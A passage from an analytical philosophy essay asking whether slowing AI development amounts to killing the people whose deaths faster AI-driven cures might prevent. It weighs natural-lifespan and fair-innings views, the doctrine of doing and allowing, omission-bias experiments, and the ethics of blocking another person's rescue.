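Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center for bioethics, gave the best-known argument for treating deaths from aging differently from other deaths in *Setting Limits* (1987). He thought people have a natural lifespan, by the end of which they have had the chance to do most of what life offers, such as work, love and raise children. He thought it ended in the late seventies or early eighties, and that death after that was sad but acceptable. Callahan wanted the state to help everyone reach that age and, beyond it, to pay for relieving suffering instead of prolonging life. He also wanted research on extending life to aim no further than that age. On his view, delaying a cure for childhood leukaemia does serious harm, while delaying the rejuvenation of 90-year-olds does little.

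Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, doubted that longer lives would be better ones. In "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001), he argued that people take life seriously, and love and create as they do, because they know it will end. He asked whether a Don Juan would be happier with 1,250 conquests than with 1,000. In Bostrom's fable, the king's chief adviser on morality speaks lines very close to Kass's, and a small boy interrupts the debate to protest that the dragon ate his grandmother. The boy's objection is a good one, because any wisdom a society may gain from mortality is little comfort to the people who die.

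Callahan and Kass have a stronger case against greatly extended lives than against cures for the diseases of old age. Ashwin and colleagues estimated how much global life expectancy, now about 73, would rise if each group of diseases disappeared. Ending the diseases that mainly harm infants would add 3.3 years, and ending the two groups that peak in earlier and later adulthood would add 0.8 and 1.2 years. Ending the aging-related group would add 17.4 years, bringing the average to just over 90. It would go no higher because old people would still die of infections and other illnesses. Amodei's forecast of a lifespan of 150 therefore requires more than curing every disease in the aging-related group.

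An average of 90 is only about ten years beyond Callahan's limit, and many of the people who would benefit now die well before that limit. A believer in natural lifespans therefore has good reason to want those cures soon. Ashwin and colleagues also found that the benefits grow faster than the reduction in disease. By 2050, eliminating the aging-related diseases would bring 5.9 times as many healthy years as reducing them by a quarter, not the four times expected if gains were proportional, because people who survive one disease live long enough to benefit from the next cure. But they grouped the diseases by statistics alone, and they warn that the grouping does not imply that aging is a single process or that medicine can alter it.

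### Fair innings and full cups

The "fair innings" argument, set out by the philosopher John Harris in *The Value of Life* (1985), is about fairness between people. It holds that someone who reaches about 70 has had a fair share of life, while someone who dies at 20 has been cheated of it. Harris wrote that dying when one wants to live is always a misfortune, but that dying in old age "is not a tragedy". He was never wholly convinced by the argument, because he also thought that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal stake in the rest of their life, however short. In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams proposed a numerical version, in which health planners would give extra weight to a year of healthy life for people unlikely to reach a normal total of healthy years, and less weight for people who had passed it.

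The fair innings argument was meant for cases in which saving one patient means losing another, as when two patients need a hospital's only free bed. Delaying a cure does not give an old person's treatment to someone younger. The argument is therefore a reason to give more weight to a child's death from a slowdown, but hardly a reason to exclude an 80-year-old's.

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom distinguishes fair innings from the "full cup" view, that years beyond about 70 add little to a life because it is already full. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably lengthen to match, but on the full cup view the years after about 70 would still add little. He writes that anyone who accepts the full cup view should want superintelligence significantly later, because so much of its promised benefit is extra years of life that have little value on that view.

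Bostrom rejects the view that another year of life is worth less in old age, because he thinks it confuses age with what now comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If someone of 90 had the body of a 20-year-old and friends who could expect to live as long as she could, it is hard to see why the next year should be worth less to her than it was at 30. He also rejects the simpler idea that people have a weaker claim to more life the longer they have lived. Suppose a boy of 10 and a man of 20 will both die at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them reach 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the boy has a stronger claim merely because he has lived less.

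Bostrom's reply to the full cup view works best if AI delivers rejuvenation. If it only cures diseases one at a time, many of the added years will resemble old age as it is now. For that case he relies on *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, in which Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients how much of a year in their present health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. On average, they valued a year in their present health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up one month at most, although fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. Relatives and others who might have to make decisions for the patients tended to guess that they would give up more time, and a fifth of the guesses were wrong by at least three months.

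Joel Tsevat, who led the study, told the Los Angeles Times for *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* that people adapt to conditions they once thought unendurable. The study covers only patients well enough to be interviewed and understand the task, and 6 per cent of them would have chosen two weeks or less in good health over a year in their current health. It is good evidence that younger people underrate life at 85. But it compares an old person's year in poor health with the same person's year in good health, so it doesn't show whether either is worth as much as a year at 25. It also doesn't address fairness, since a patient can value her remaining years highly and still agree that a child should have the last hospital bed.

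The choice between these views changes the number of deaths less than the guesses about how likely AI is to deliver cures and how far a slowdown would delay them, each of which can change the total severalfold. WHO's figures imply that about 56 per cent of deaths remain after excluding people who die of a noncommunicable disease at 70 or later. In the earlier worked example, a one-year delay to AI meant 4.65 million expected deaths. Excluding the same group lowers that number to about 2.6 million, if AI would prevent the same share of deaths at every age.

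The effect on years of life can be much larger. If rejuvenation gave a 40-year-old the 1,400 years in Bostrom's estimate, only 30 of them, or about 2 per cent, would come before she turned 70. Someone who thinks a life is full at 70 can therefore count more than half of the deaths in an accelerationist's estimate but almost none of the added years.

### Responsibility when no remedy exists yet

A death can be very bad without being anyone's fault. If lightning kills a woman of 30, she loses as much as if someone had shot her, but nobody has wronged her. We can use Nagel's account to judge how much she lost, but to hold someone responsible, we also need to know what that person did, or failed to do despite a duty to do it. Bostrom's fable and de Grey's figures support the view that deaths from aging are a great loss. That is enough for the cost claim, but showing that someone is responsible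 for those deaths requires a further argument.

People can be responsible for a future death even if no remedy for it exists when they act, though not for the deaths of people who die today of conditions nobody can treat. Suppose a health minister cancels a vaccine programme for no good reason, a year before it would have succeeded, and a child dies of the disease three years later. The minister bears some responsibility for the death, even though no vaccine existed when he acted and the child may not have been born yet. If he had instead declined to start a programme that might have produced a vaccine in 30 years, we would hesitate to blame him at all, partly because it is unclear whether he owed anyone that research.

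In "Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty" (2005), Harris argued that we have a duty to support medical research and take part in it, including as trial subjects. His main argument was that we should prevent serious harm when we can do so without an unreasonable burden on ourselves, and that if we don't, we accept responsibility for the harm that follows. He concluded that we should support medical research because it prevents serious harm. He also argued from fairness that we all benefit from research other people took part in, so we are free riders if we refuse to do our share.

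An accelerationist could extend Harris's argument, which was not about AI, by saying that if people have a duty to help produce cures, those who delay cures violate that duty and are responsible for the resulting deaths. This is the most direct way to argue that people can be responsible for deaths even when the remedy doesn't exist yet.

Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple replied in 2007 that Harris had shown only that supporting research is good. They agreed that we ought to help others and give something back, but held that each of us may choose when, where and how. On their view, someone who spends her weekends feeding the homeless does not fail in her duty by never joining a drug trial. Iain Brassington also concluded that year that neither fairness nor the duty to rescue creates a compelling duty to research.

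The comparison with rescue is the weaker part of Harris's argument. A bystander who sees a child drowning knows who needs help and what would save her, but a person deciding whether to join a trial doesn't know whom it might save or whether it will save anyone. If every failure to support research made us responsible for the deaths that research might have prevented, a talented student who became a violinist instead of a cancer researcher would share responsibility for deaths from cancer, as would every accelerationist who could have given more to laboratories.

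Deaths that are already preventable pose a problem for the accelerationist's argument. Malaria kills 600,000 to 700,000 people a year, depending on the estimate, and existing bed nets and drugs would save many of them. If we are responsible for deaths we could have helped prevent, our responsibility is clearest where the remedy is cheap and known to work. Someone who calls a slowdown murder because it would delay cures that may arrive in the 2030s, but gives nothing towards bed nets, seems to apply the principle only to other people.

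In a 1969 essay on experiments with human subjects, the philosopher Hans Jonas rejected a general duty to pursue medical progress. He called progress "an optional goal" and said that there was nothing sacred about its pace. He thought that slower progress against disease would not threaten society, but that losing its moral values in a ruthless pursuit of science would. Jonas admitted that this was hard on patients whose diseases had no cure yet. An accelerationist can reply that those patients are the people who matter here, and that their deaths are no less bad because society survives them. That is a good reason to speed up safe research, but it does not show that everyone who declines to do so has killed those patients.

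Harris's principle requires us to prevent harm only when we reasonably can, given the risks and burdens involved. He had in mind the modest risks that volunteers accept in a trial. Supporters of a slowdown believe that fast AI development endangers everyone, including people who never volunteered. If they are right, a duty to rescue patients does not require developing AI at full speed, just as it would not require an ambulance driver to speed through a crowd.

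But his critics' reply is a better defense of people who don't help than of people who stop others from helping. The violinist does not hinder cancer research, whereas a legislator who bans a line of research stops scientists who were willing to do it and investors who were willing to fund it. The freedom to choose which good causes to support does not obviously include a freedom to stop other people from supporting theirs.

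## Killing and letting die

Most people believe that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Philosophers call the general principle the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. The doctrine is a problem for the murder claim because if a patient dies of cancer during an AI pause, the people who supported the pause did not cause her cancer. An accelerationist who wants to keep the word "murder" has to argue either that a slowdown does harm rather than allowing it, or that letting people die can be as bad as killing them.

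The doctrine fits a judgment that is very hard to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an example from Frances Kamm in which venomous snakes are about to overrun a town and a driver is taking five people to hospital for an antidote. Someone is blocking the road, and the driver will arrive in time only if he runs that person over. Kamm thinks he must not do it, even though five people will die instead of one. If killing were no worse than letting die, he presumably should run the person over.

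### Where the line runs

Whether someone does harm or allows it doesn't depend simply on whether they move. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a man who finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. If he stays there, she suffocates, and he seems to have killed her by keeping still. In another of Bennett's cases, a benefactor rings her attorney to cancel a regular payment that would have fed a starving child. Her call looks more like letting the child die than killing him.

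Nor does the line depend on how certain the harm is. A poisoner whose dose has a 20 per cent chance of failing still kills the victim if it works, while someone who is alone with a houseplant can guarantee its death by not watering it. So doubts about whether AI would have cured anyone don't, by themselves, turn a slowdown into a case of allowing. (Intention is a separate matter too, since people can kill by accident and can let someone die on purpose.)

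Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who devised the first trolley problem, looked instead at how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. She distinguished four relations, illustrated here with a boulder that rolls downhill and crushes a man:

| Foot's term | Example | Doing or allowing? |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Pushing the boulder to start it rolling | Doing |
| Sustaining | Pushing it again when it was about to stop | Doing |
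| Enabling | Removing a rock that would have stopped it | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent | Not blocking its path when you could have | Allowing |

Cancer and heart disease are already killing people, whatever happens to AI. A company that postpones its next model neither starts these diseases nor keeps them going, so on Foot's account it at most fails to prevent some deaths. A legislator who stops other people's research is more like someone who removes an obstacle that would have stopped a harm, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as allowing the harm.

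Foot thought the distinction mattered because of the rights behind it. We have negative rights not to be interfered with and positive rights to be helped. Interfering with someone is usually harder to justify than not helping them, so doing harm is usually harder to justify than allowing it.

Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, tried to explain why negative rights should be stronger than positive rights. Suppose a man is trapped on a road, and others may run him over whenever they would gain more than he would lose. His refusal would then make no difference. Quinn concluded that the man's body would not really be his, and that "it seems rather to belong to the human community". For a person's body to be his own, he must sometimes be able to refuse its use even when others need it more.

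Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows that some rights must take priority, but not which ones. A society could arbitrarily give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, and she couldn't see that Quinn's reasoning ruled this out. Fiona Woollard has tried to fill the gap by arguing that something can belong to me only if other people must not intrude on it and their needs must not dictate what I do with it. The first of these protections is a constraint against doing harm. The second is a permission to allow harm, and it probably covers a company that wants to wait before it trains a larger model.

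### The bathtub and the pond

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), the philosopher James Rachels attacked the moral distinction between killing and letting die with two cases that he meant to be alike in every other way. Smith will inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but when he enters the bathroom, an accident leaves the boy unconscious under the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In his view, if most real killings are worse than most real cases of letting die, the reason must be something else, such as the killer's motives.

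Rachels's argument is less useful to an accelerationist than it looks. Jones wants the boy dead, could save him with almost no effort and knows that he could. People who support an AI pause don't want patients to die, and they can't know whether faster AI would have saved them. If motives and circumstances are what make most killings so bad, as Rachels held, then most supporters of a slowdown are morally very different from both Smith and Jones.

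Some philosophers deny that Smith and Jones are equally bad. Kamm thinks that if killing the man responsible would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill argued in 2018 that the cases aren't properly matched, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and decides to kill him anyway. That seems worse than what either Smith or Jones did, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

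Shelly Kagan made a more general reply in 1988, even though he also rejects the distinction. He argued that even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, it doesn't follow that the difference between killing and letting die never matters. That inference assumes that each morally relevant factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none anywhere. Kagan called this the additive fallacy. Factors might multiply instead, in which case doubling one has no effect when another is zero.

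Self-defence shows how this could happen. If a woman may kill an attacker to save her own life, she may also let him drown when he falls into a river while chasing her. Killing him and letting him die are equally permissible, but nobody would infer that the same is true when the victim is an innocent stranger. The same fallacy could support the opposite conclusion if someone took the cases of the driver and the snakes as proof that killing is always worse.

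Quinn thought the bathtub cases missed the point for a different reason. He took the doctrine to be about how hard an act is to justify, and to imply little about how bad an unjustified act is. Police officers can justify entering a house without permission more easily than ordinary citizens can. But if they break in for no good reason, their conduct is at least as bad as a burglar's. Similarly, letting someone die may be easier to justify than killing, but just as bad when it is unjustified.

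An accelerationist could accept all of this, including that a slowdown only allows deaths, and argue that allowing them without justification is as bad as killing. This argument is more careful than Andreessen's, but it still depends on step 5, that nothing justifies the delay. Quinn's account makes that step harder to show, because it takes a weaker reason to justify allowing deaths than to justify causing them.

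The other famous challenge comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who imagined walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer said he ought to wade in and save the child, even though his clothes would get muddy, because the child's death would be far worse. He argued that neither the distance to the victim nor the number of other people who could help changes this duty, so people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief than they do.

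The pond argument requires only that letting someone die is seriously wrong when saving them would take little sacrifice. A defender of the doctrine can accept this, because it doesn't imply that letting die is as bad as killing. Rachels went further in *Killing and starving to death*, a companion to his paper on euthanasia, where he argued that our duty not to let people starve is as strong as our duty not to kill them.

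Singer later asked whether failing to help the distant poor was the moral equivalent of murder. He listed several differences that might explain why we think it isn't: someone who spends money on luxuries usually has no malice toward the poor, can't be sure that a donation would have saved anyone, and would need heroic effort to save everyone in need. He did not think these differences made letting die acceptable. The first two also apply to most people who want to slow AI.

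### Can anyone define the distinction?

Kagan and Bennett doubted that any definition can both match how people sort cases and explain why the sorting should matter. Suppose we say a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had he never existed. Kagan imagined a new king who refuses food to his younger brother, who then starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. The definition therefore makes the king a killer, though he only let his brother die.

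Howard-Snyder found the opposite mistake in a revised definition, which depends on what would have happened if the person had been absent. An SS officer, Franz, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. The definition implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd.

Kagan then tried asking whether the harm would have occurred if the person had *behaved* differently. On this test the distinction disappears, because a victim I push under the water would have lived if I had behaved differently, and so would one I watch drown.

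Step 3 of the accelerationist's argument is a claim of this kind, so counting deaths more accurately cannot settle whether a slowdown kills people or lets them die.

Bennett proposed his own definition, on which a person's conduct makes a positive contribution to a harm if most of the ways he could have behaved would have avoided it. Pouring salt on a slug meets this definition, because nearly anything else I might have done would have spared it. Failing to move a slug before a car crushes it does not, because nearly anything else I might have done would also have left it on the road. Bennett thought this difference underlies the distinction between killing and letting die, but that it has no moral importance. He suggested that we think killing is worse because it is usually easier to avoid.

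In one problem case for Bennett's definition, a man called Henry is near a tiny electric circuit. If he keeps still, dust will settle on the circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement would prevent it. Because almost everything Henry could do would save Bill, the definition classes his keeping still as killing, though most people would say that he lets Bill die. Bennett replied that such cases are so unusual that our intuitions about them mislead us. That may be true, but the same could be said of many examples in this debate, including Bennett's own.

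Samuel Scheffler has argued that we can't do without some distinction like the one between killing and letting die, even if nobody agrees on how to define it. Holding yourself to any moral standard means taking special responsibility for what you do, as opposed to everything you might have prevented. That seems right, and the failure to define the distinction casts little doubt on clear cases such as shooting someone or failing to donate. It is a bigger problem for borderline cases, such as a law against developing AI.

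### Experiments on omission bias

Psychologists have tested how strongly people hold this distinction and whether it leads them to make mistakes. Omission bias is their term for the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, or to choose inaction even when it does more harm.

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published an early experiment in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) and summarised the results in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994). People imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most people set their limit well below 9, and the reluctant ones averaged about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

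The reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when the researchers said that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would otherwise have died of flu. It grew when they said that only an unidentifiable group was at risk from the vaccine, although this did not change the overall chance of death.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to judge John, a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, his opponent orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both, the opponent gets a stomach ache and John wins. Sixty-five per cent of the students rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. A second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet,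 produced almost the same result, at 68 per cent.

People may judge the action worse because they take it as a sign of worse intentions. In a follow-up, John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it himself. Of the 33 students who thought John's intentions were the same in both endings, 10, or just under a third, still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. The follow-up also differed from the first experiment in other ways, so intention may not account for the whole drop in the effect.

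Another of their experiments was closer to a policy choice. Forty-eight people rated two options for patients with an infection that had a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage: doing nothing, or a treatment that prevented this damage but had a 15 per cent chance of causing brain damage itself. They took the part of a doctor, a patient and a public health official in turn. In 13 per cent of their comparisons they preferred to do nothing, at the greater risk. When the researchers swapped the two risks, people preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 2 per cent. One of those who favoured doing nothing explained that with the treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

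These were small studies of students, and critics suspected that the results came from showing each person both versions. To test this, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, 2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. People who read about the harmful act still rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the act would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the omission about five times in eight, compared with four in eight by chance.

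Jamison and colleagues also found that people saw the act as more intentional than the omission, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations. Some of the difference in blame may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about what the character intended.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman then combined 49 effects from 21 samples in a meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022). The average effect was again 0.45, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, or from very small to fairly large. There were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, though the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. That fits *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory study of generosity that found no such effect in people's own choices.

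The pattern also holds for a wide range of offences. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban found that people judged the omission less wrong than the act for 11 of 12 violations. For euthanasia, participants recommended an average of 15 months in prison for the act and 10 for the omission.

### What a bias can show about morality

These experiments don't show that the distinction between killing and letting die is a known mental error, though an accelerationist might conclude that they do. Spranca and colleagues chose cases in which they believed there was no moral difference, citing Bennett and Singer among others, and called people biased for seeing one. Someone who agrees with Quinn can read the same data as evidence that most people notice a real difference. How many people hold a moral belief, and how strongly, doesn't settle whether it is true.

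The vaccination experiment comes closest to exposing a real mistake. The same child faces both risks, and the parent presumably wants the child to live. A parent who refuses a vaccine with a 6 in 10,000 chance of killing the child, and so leaves the child with a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu, makes the child less safe and benefits nobody. Quinn's defence of the distinction doesn't excuse the refusal, because vaccinating the child wouldn't sacrifice the child for anyone else. But AI policies affect different people in different ways, so one parent's choice about one child is a poor model for them.

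Omission bias could still affect how people judge a slowdown. It may help explain why officials find deaths from a delayed drug easier to accept than deaths from a drug they approved, and it would be a bad reason to ignore patients who might die because AI came later. But the bias doesn't consistently favour caution about AI, because releasing a dangerous model and passing a law to ban one are both actions.

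Wording can also affect people's choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In one group, 72 per cent preferred a plan to a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people for certain. Only 22 per cent of another group chose the same plan when told that 400 people would die. Similarly, an accelerationist can say that a slowdown causes 4.65 million deaths, and a supporter of the slowdown can say that it leaves 4.65 million people unsaved, even if they agree on all the forecasts.

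Kamm replies that the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't depend on such wording. The driver in her snake example must not run over the person in the road, although everyone involved stands to lose a life. She thinks that to decide whether someone does harm or allows it, we should ask what would happen if that person did not intervene. AI would arrive sooner if a legislator did not intervene, but a company's AI would not arrive if the company stopped taking part altogether.

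Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues suggest a further reason to be careful with the word "murder". They found that people's moral opinion of an act influenced whether they classified it as doing or allowing. So someone may see slowing AI as killing because they already think it is wrong. Their feeling that it is killing would then not be further evidence that it is wrong.

### The price of a life

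An accelerationist might reject the distinction altogether and say that every preventable death is murder by whoever could have prevented it. On that view, nearly everyone with money to spare, including people who invest in AI, is a murderer, because they could have paid for more of the bed nets mentioned earlier.

The cost of preventing a death is fairly well known. In May 2026 GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, approved a grant of $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) says that the grant will buy 92 million nets and should avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives a similar figure, $4,000 per life saved, for a programme that provides children with preventive malaria medicine. These are estimates too, but they rest on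 existing remedies that researchers have tested many times. GiveWell also estimates, in *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, that half of the nets would have gone out anyway, whereas the raw counts of deaths from an AI delay make no allowance for what would have happened anyway.

An investor who puts $1 million into an AI start-up could instead have prevented about 240 deaths by buying nets, at $4,100 a life. Javorsky expects private markets to spend $540 billion on superintelligence in 2026, a rate at which they would spend the equivalent of the whole grant in four and a half hours. Charities could not spend $540 billion at the same price per life, because the cheapest ways of saving lives would run out. If failing to prevent a death is murder, these investors are responsible for far more certain murders than anyone who signed a letter asking for a pause.

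They might answer that their investments will save more lives than nets would. Suppose, generously, that a year's spending brings advanced AI forward by a year. With the 4.65 million expected deaths from the earlier worked example, the cost is about $116,000 per death prevented, 28 times the cost with nets. Even with the raw count of 62 million deaths, it is $8,700, about twice the cost with nets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to investors, because they hope to get their money back and AI may bring other benefits. But they could invest first and buy nets with the profits.

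The objection shows how much an accelerationist commits himself to by accepting the principle. He can accept that almost everyone in a rich country is a mass murderer, in which case the term no longer singles out people who want to slow AI. Or he can say that failing to prevent a death is usually less bad than killing, and then he needs some other reason for calling a slowdown murder. The objection doesn't prove that slowing AI is innocent, because an accusation can be true even if the accuser is a hypocrite, and an accelerationist who gave most of his income to malaria charities wouldn't be one.

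The obvious reply is that blocking progress differs from declining to pay for it. A legislator who bans research stops other people from doing it, whereas a violinist who never took it up does not. An investor who buys no bed nets also leaves other donors free to buy them. Andreessen's sentence fits this reading, since it is about AI that someone prevented, not AI that nobody chose to fund. Kamm's work gives the reply some support. She thinks letting die is easier to accept than killing partly because the victim loses only what he would have had through the help of the person who lets him die. Patients who die because of a ban lose what other people would have given them.

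An accelerationist could add that a legislator gives up nothing by not voting for a ban, while a donor gives up money to buy nets. On Bennett's view that difference would matter, because it is worse to bring about harm that is easy to avoid. But a legislator gives up nothing by voting against the ban only if fast AI development is safe.

The distinction between blocking and declining is the accelerationist's best answer to the bed net example. But if he uses it, he can no longer rely on Rachels or Bennett to dismiss the difference between doing and allowing, because he needs a difference of the same general kind to excuse the investor. The distinction also excuses some of the people he accuses, such as a company that delays its own next model and leaves its rivals free to carry on. Like the investor, that company withholds help it might have given but prevents nobody else from saving lives.

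## Stopping someone else's rescue

A legislature that bans AI development does more than decline to help, because it stops other people's research. If that research would have saved someone who dies without it, the ban prevents a rescue. It is bad to stay on the beach while a child drowns, but it seems much worse to hold back the lifeguard. So an accelerationist can accept that killing is worse than letting die and still argue that a ban is closer to killing.

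### Nets under burning buildings

Philosophers usually approach the problem through cases where someone removes something that was keeping a victim safe. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, treated this as a way of allowing harm, so on her view a law that blocks a future cure only allows the deaths that follow. But Foot mentioned such cases briefly before discussing people who fail to step in, so her article gives little reason to think that removing a protection and failing to step in are morally alike.

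Removing a barrier is sometimes plainly killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an innocent man standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck while someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. The lever only removes the floor, but pulling it kills him. Jonathan Schaffer points out that many guns work similarly, because the trigger releases a barrier. Samuel Rickless, who defends the view that removing a barrier only allows harm, replies that nothing threatened the man on the gallows until the lever moved, so whoever pulled it started the fatal sequence. His reply would help supporters of an AI ban, since cancer threatens people with or without a ban.

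That view is harder to take of the cases in McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), where the threat does come first. A man jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a self-standing net to catch him. In one version, the man's enemy takes the net away when the firefighter's back is turned. In another, the firefighter moves it himself to catch two people at the next building. McMahan thought that the enemy kills the man but the firefighter lets him die, although both remove the net.

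McMahan's explanation is that someone who removes aid lets the victim die if he provided the aid himself and it either wasn't working yet or still needed something from him to keep going. Otherwise he kills the victim. The firefighter's net had not yet caught anyone, so he was still giving help and could stop without killing anyone. McMahan also imagined a man who learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away 10 per cent of the man's income to save people in a poor village. If the man phones to stop the payment, he lets the villagers die, even though phoning is an action.

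One objection is that the enemy is malicious and the firefighter isn't, and Rickless thinks this distorts our judgment. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey by Woollard, answers it with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another building. Woollard thinks that if he takes his own net from under a stranger, he only allows the stranger to die, which is permissible, but if the net is the stranger's, taking it does harm and is wrong. Even if the net is his, many people would call it murder if he took it back because the fire might damage its expensive frame.

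*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that appealing to ownership introduces a moral judgment too early. McMahan wanted to define killing without assuming that it is harder to justify than letting die, but saying that something properly belongs to a man implies that he may use it as he likes. Under the paper's alternative test, which ignores ownership, you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision. By that test, anyone who switches off working life support causes the death, whoever owns the machine, though the paper adds that doing so can be permissible.

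The test also gives a clear result for AI. Legislators who ban the research cause whatever deaths the ban adds, because companies would have carried on if the legislators had made no decision. A company that chooses not to build a new model lets any resulting deaths happen, because there would also be no model if everyone at the company stopped making decisions.

The philosopher Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is neither killing nor letting die. In one of his examples, a car is heading for a cliff, and someone moves a rock that would have stopped it. Hanser agreed that this harms the driver and infringes a right against interference, as killing does, but he thought it was no worse than letting the driver die if other things are equal. Often they aren't equal, and he held that preventing a rescue is worse than letting someone die when the victim needs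 something that doesn't belong to the person who takes it away. If the rescuer is a person, whoever stops him also thwarts somebody who was trying to do good.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a third category but place it between the other two. They think that people should bear greater costs to avoid killing than to avoid removing a barrier, and greater costs to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid letting someone die. Philosophers therefore disagree a good deal about the net:

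| | The firefighter moves his own net | The enemy takes the firefighter's net |
|---|---|---|
| Foot (as usually read) and Rickless | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Quinn and Bennett | Does harm | Does harm |
| McMahan | Lets the man die | Kills him |
| Hanser | Prevents a rescue, which is about as bad as letting die | Prevents a rescue, which is worse than letting die |
| Barry and Øverland | Does something between killing and letting die | Does something between killing and letting die |

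McMahan himself doubted that the classification could matter much morally. In a passage reproduced on the page *doing and allowing*, he considered a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the entire extra life lost.

These cases involve a net that exists, whereas nobody has yet built an AI that cures cancer. Locking the firefighter in his truck before he can unload the net seems about as bad as taking it away. Stopping the town from buying a net for next year's fires is further from killing, and banning research on better nets is further still. Each of these might involve force, but the rescue becomes less definite each time. On Hanser's account, an agent prevents someone from being saved only if that person would otherwise have been saved. By that standard, whether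 an AI ban prevents any rescues depends on whether the forecasts about cures are correct.

### The surgeon and the scientist

Barnett and a critic argued about this in 2026 in the comments on Bostrom's paper about timing. Barnett had written that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. The critic objected that the word "harm" implies that regulators would be morally responsible for the deaths. The critic said you can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered the cure, or a government agency that refused to fund him.

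Barnett replied that someone who stopped a surgeon at gunpoint from saving your life would be harming you, and that a government does the same if it forcibly prevents companies from speeding up medicine. He distinguished blocking progress by force from declining to contribute to it.

The critic accepted the example but denied that force explained it, since a surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient without forcing anyone. The critic argued that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the people he might have saved, because they have no right to the results of his work unless the public has already paid for it. The critic later conceded that those people are harmed when they die, but said that the disease is responsible.

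Blaming the disease doesn't work, because it would also excuse the gunman. If he stops the surgeon from removing a burst appendix, her patient dies of appendicitis. Foot observes in *Killing and Letting Die* that when a coroner tells us what someone died of, he picks out a particular fatal sequence. The coroner would be right to say "appendicitis", but that doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for the death.

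Barnett's example has its own weaknesses. The surgeon has one patient in front of her, knows how to remove an appendix and would very probably succeed. The operation endangers nobody else, and the gunman has no good reason to stop it. Suppose instead that anaesthetic gas is leaking from the operating theatre into a ward of babies, and a safety inspector locks the surgeon out. The inspector also uses force, and the patient may die, but few people would say he murdered the patient. Barnett partly conceded this point when he said that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low.

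Someone can prevent the rescue just as effectively without force, by lying to the surgeon and sending her to the wrong hospital. But if Barnett's distinction doesn't require force, it may cover too many people. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* mentions someone who weighs in on a grant application that would have succeeded without their input. An honest reviewer who advises against a cancer project has, in a sense, blocked it, but hardly anyone would compare her to the gunman.

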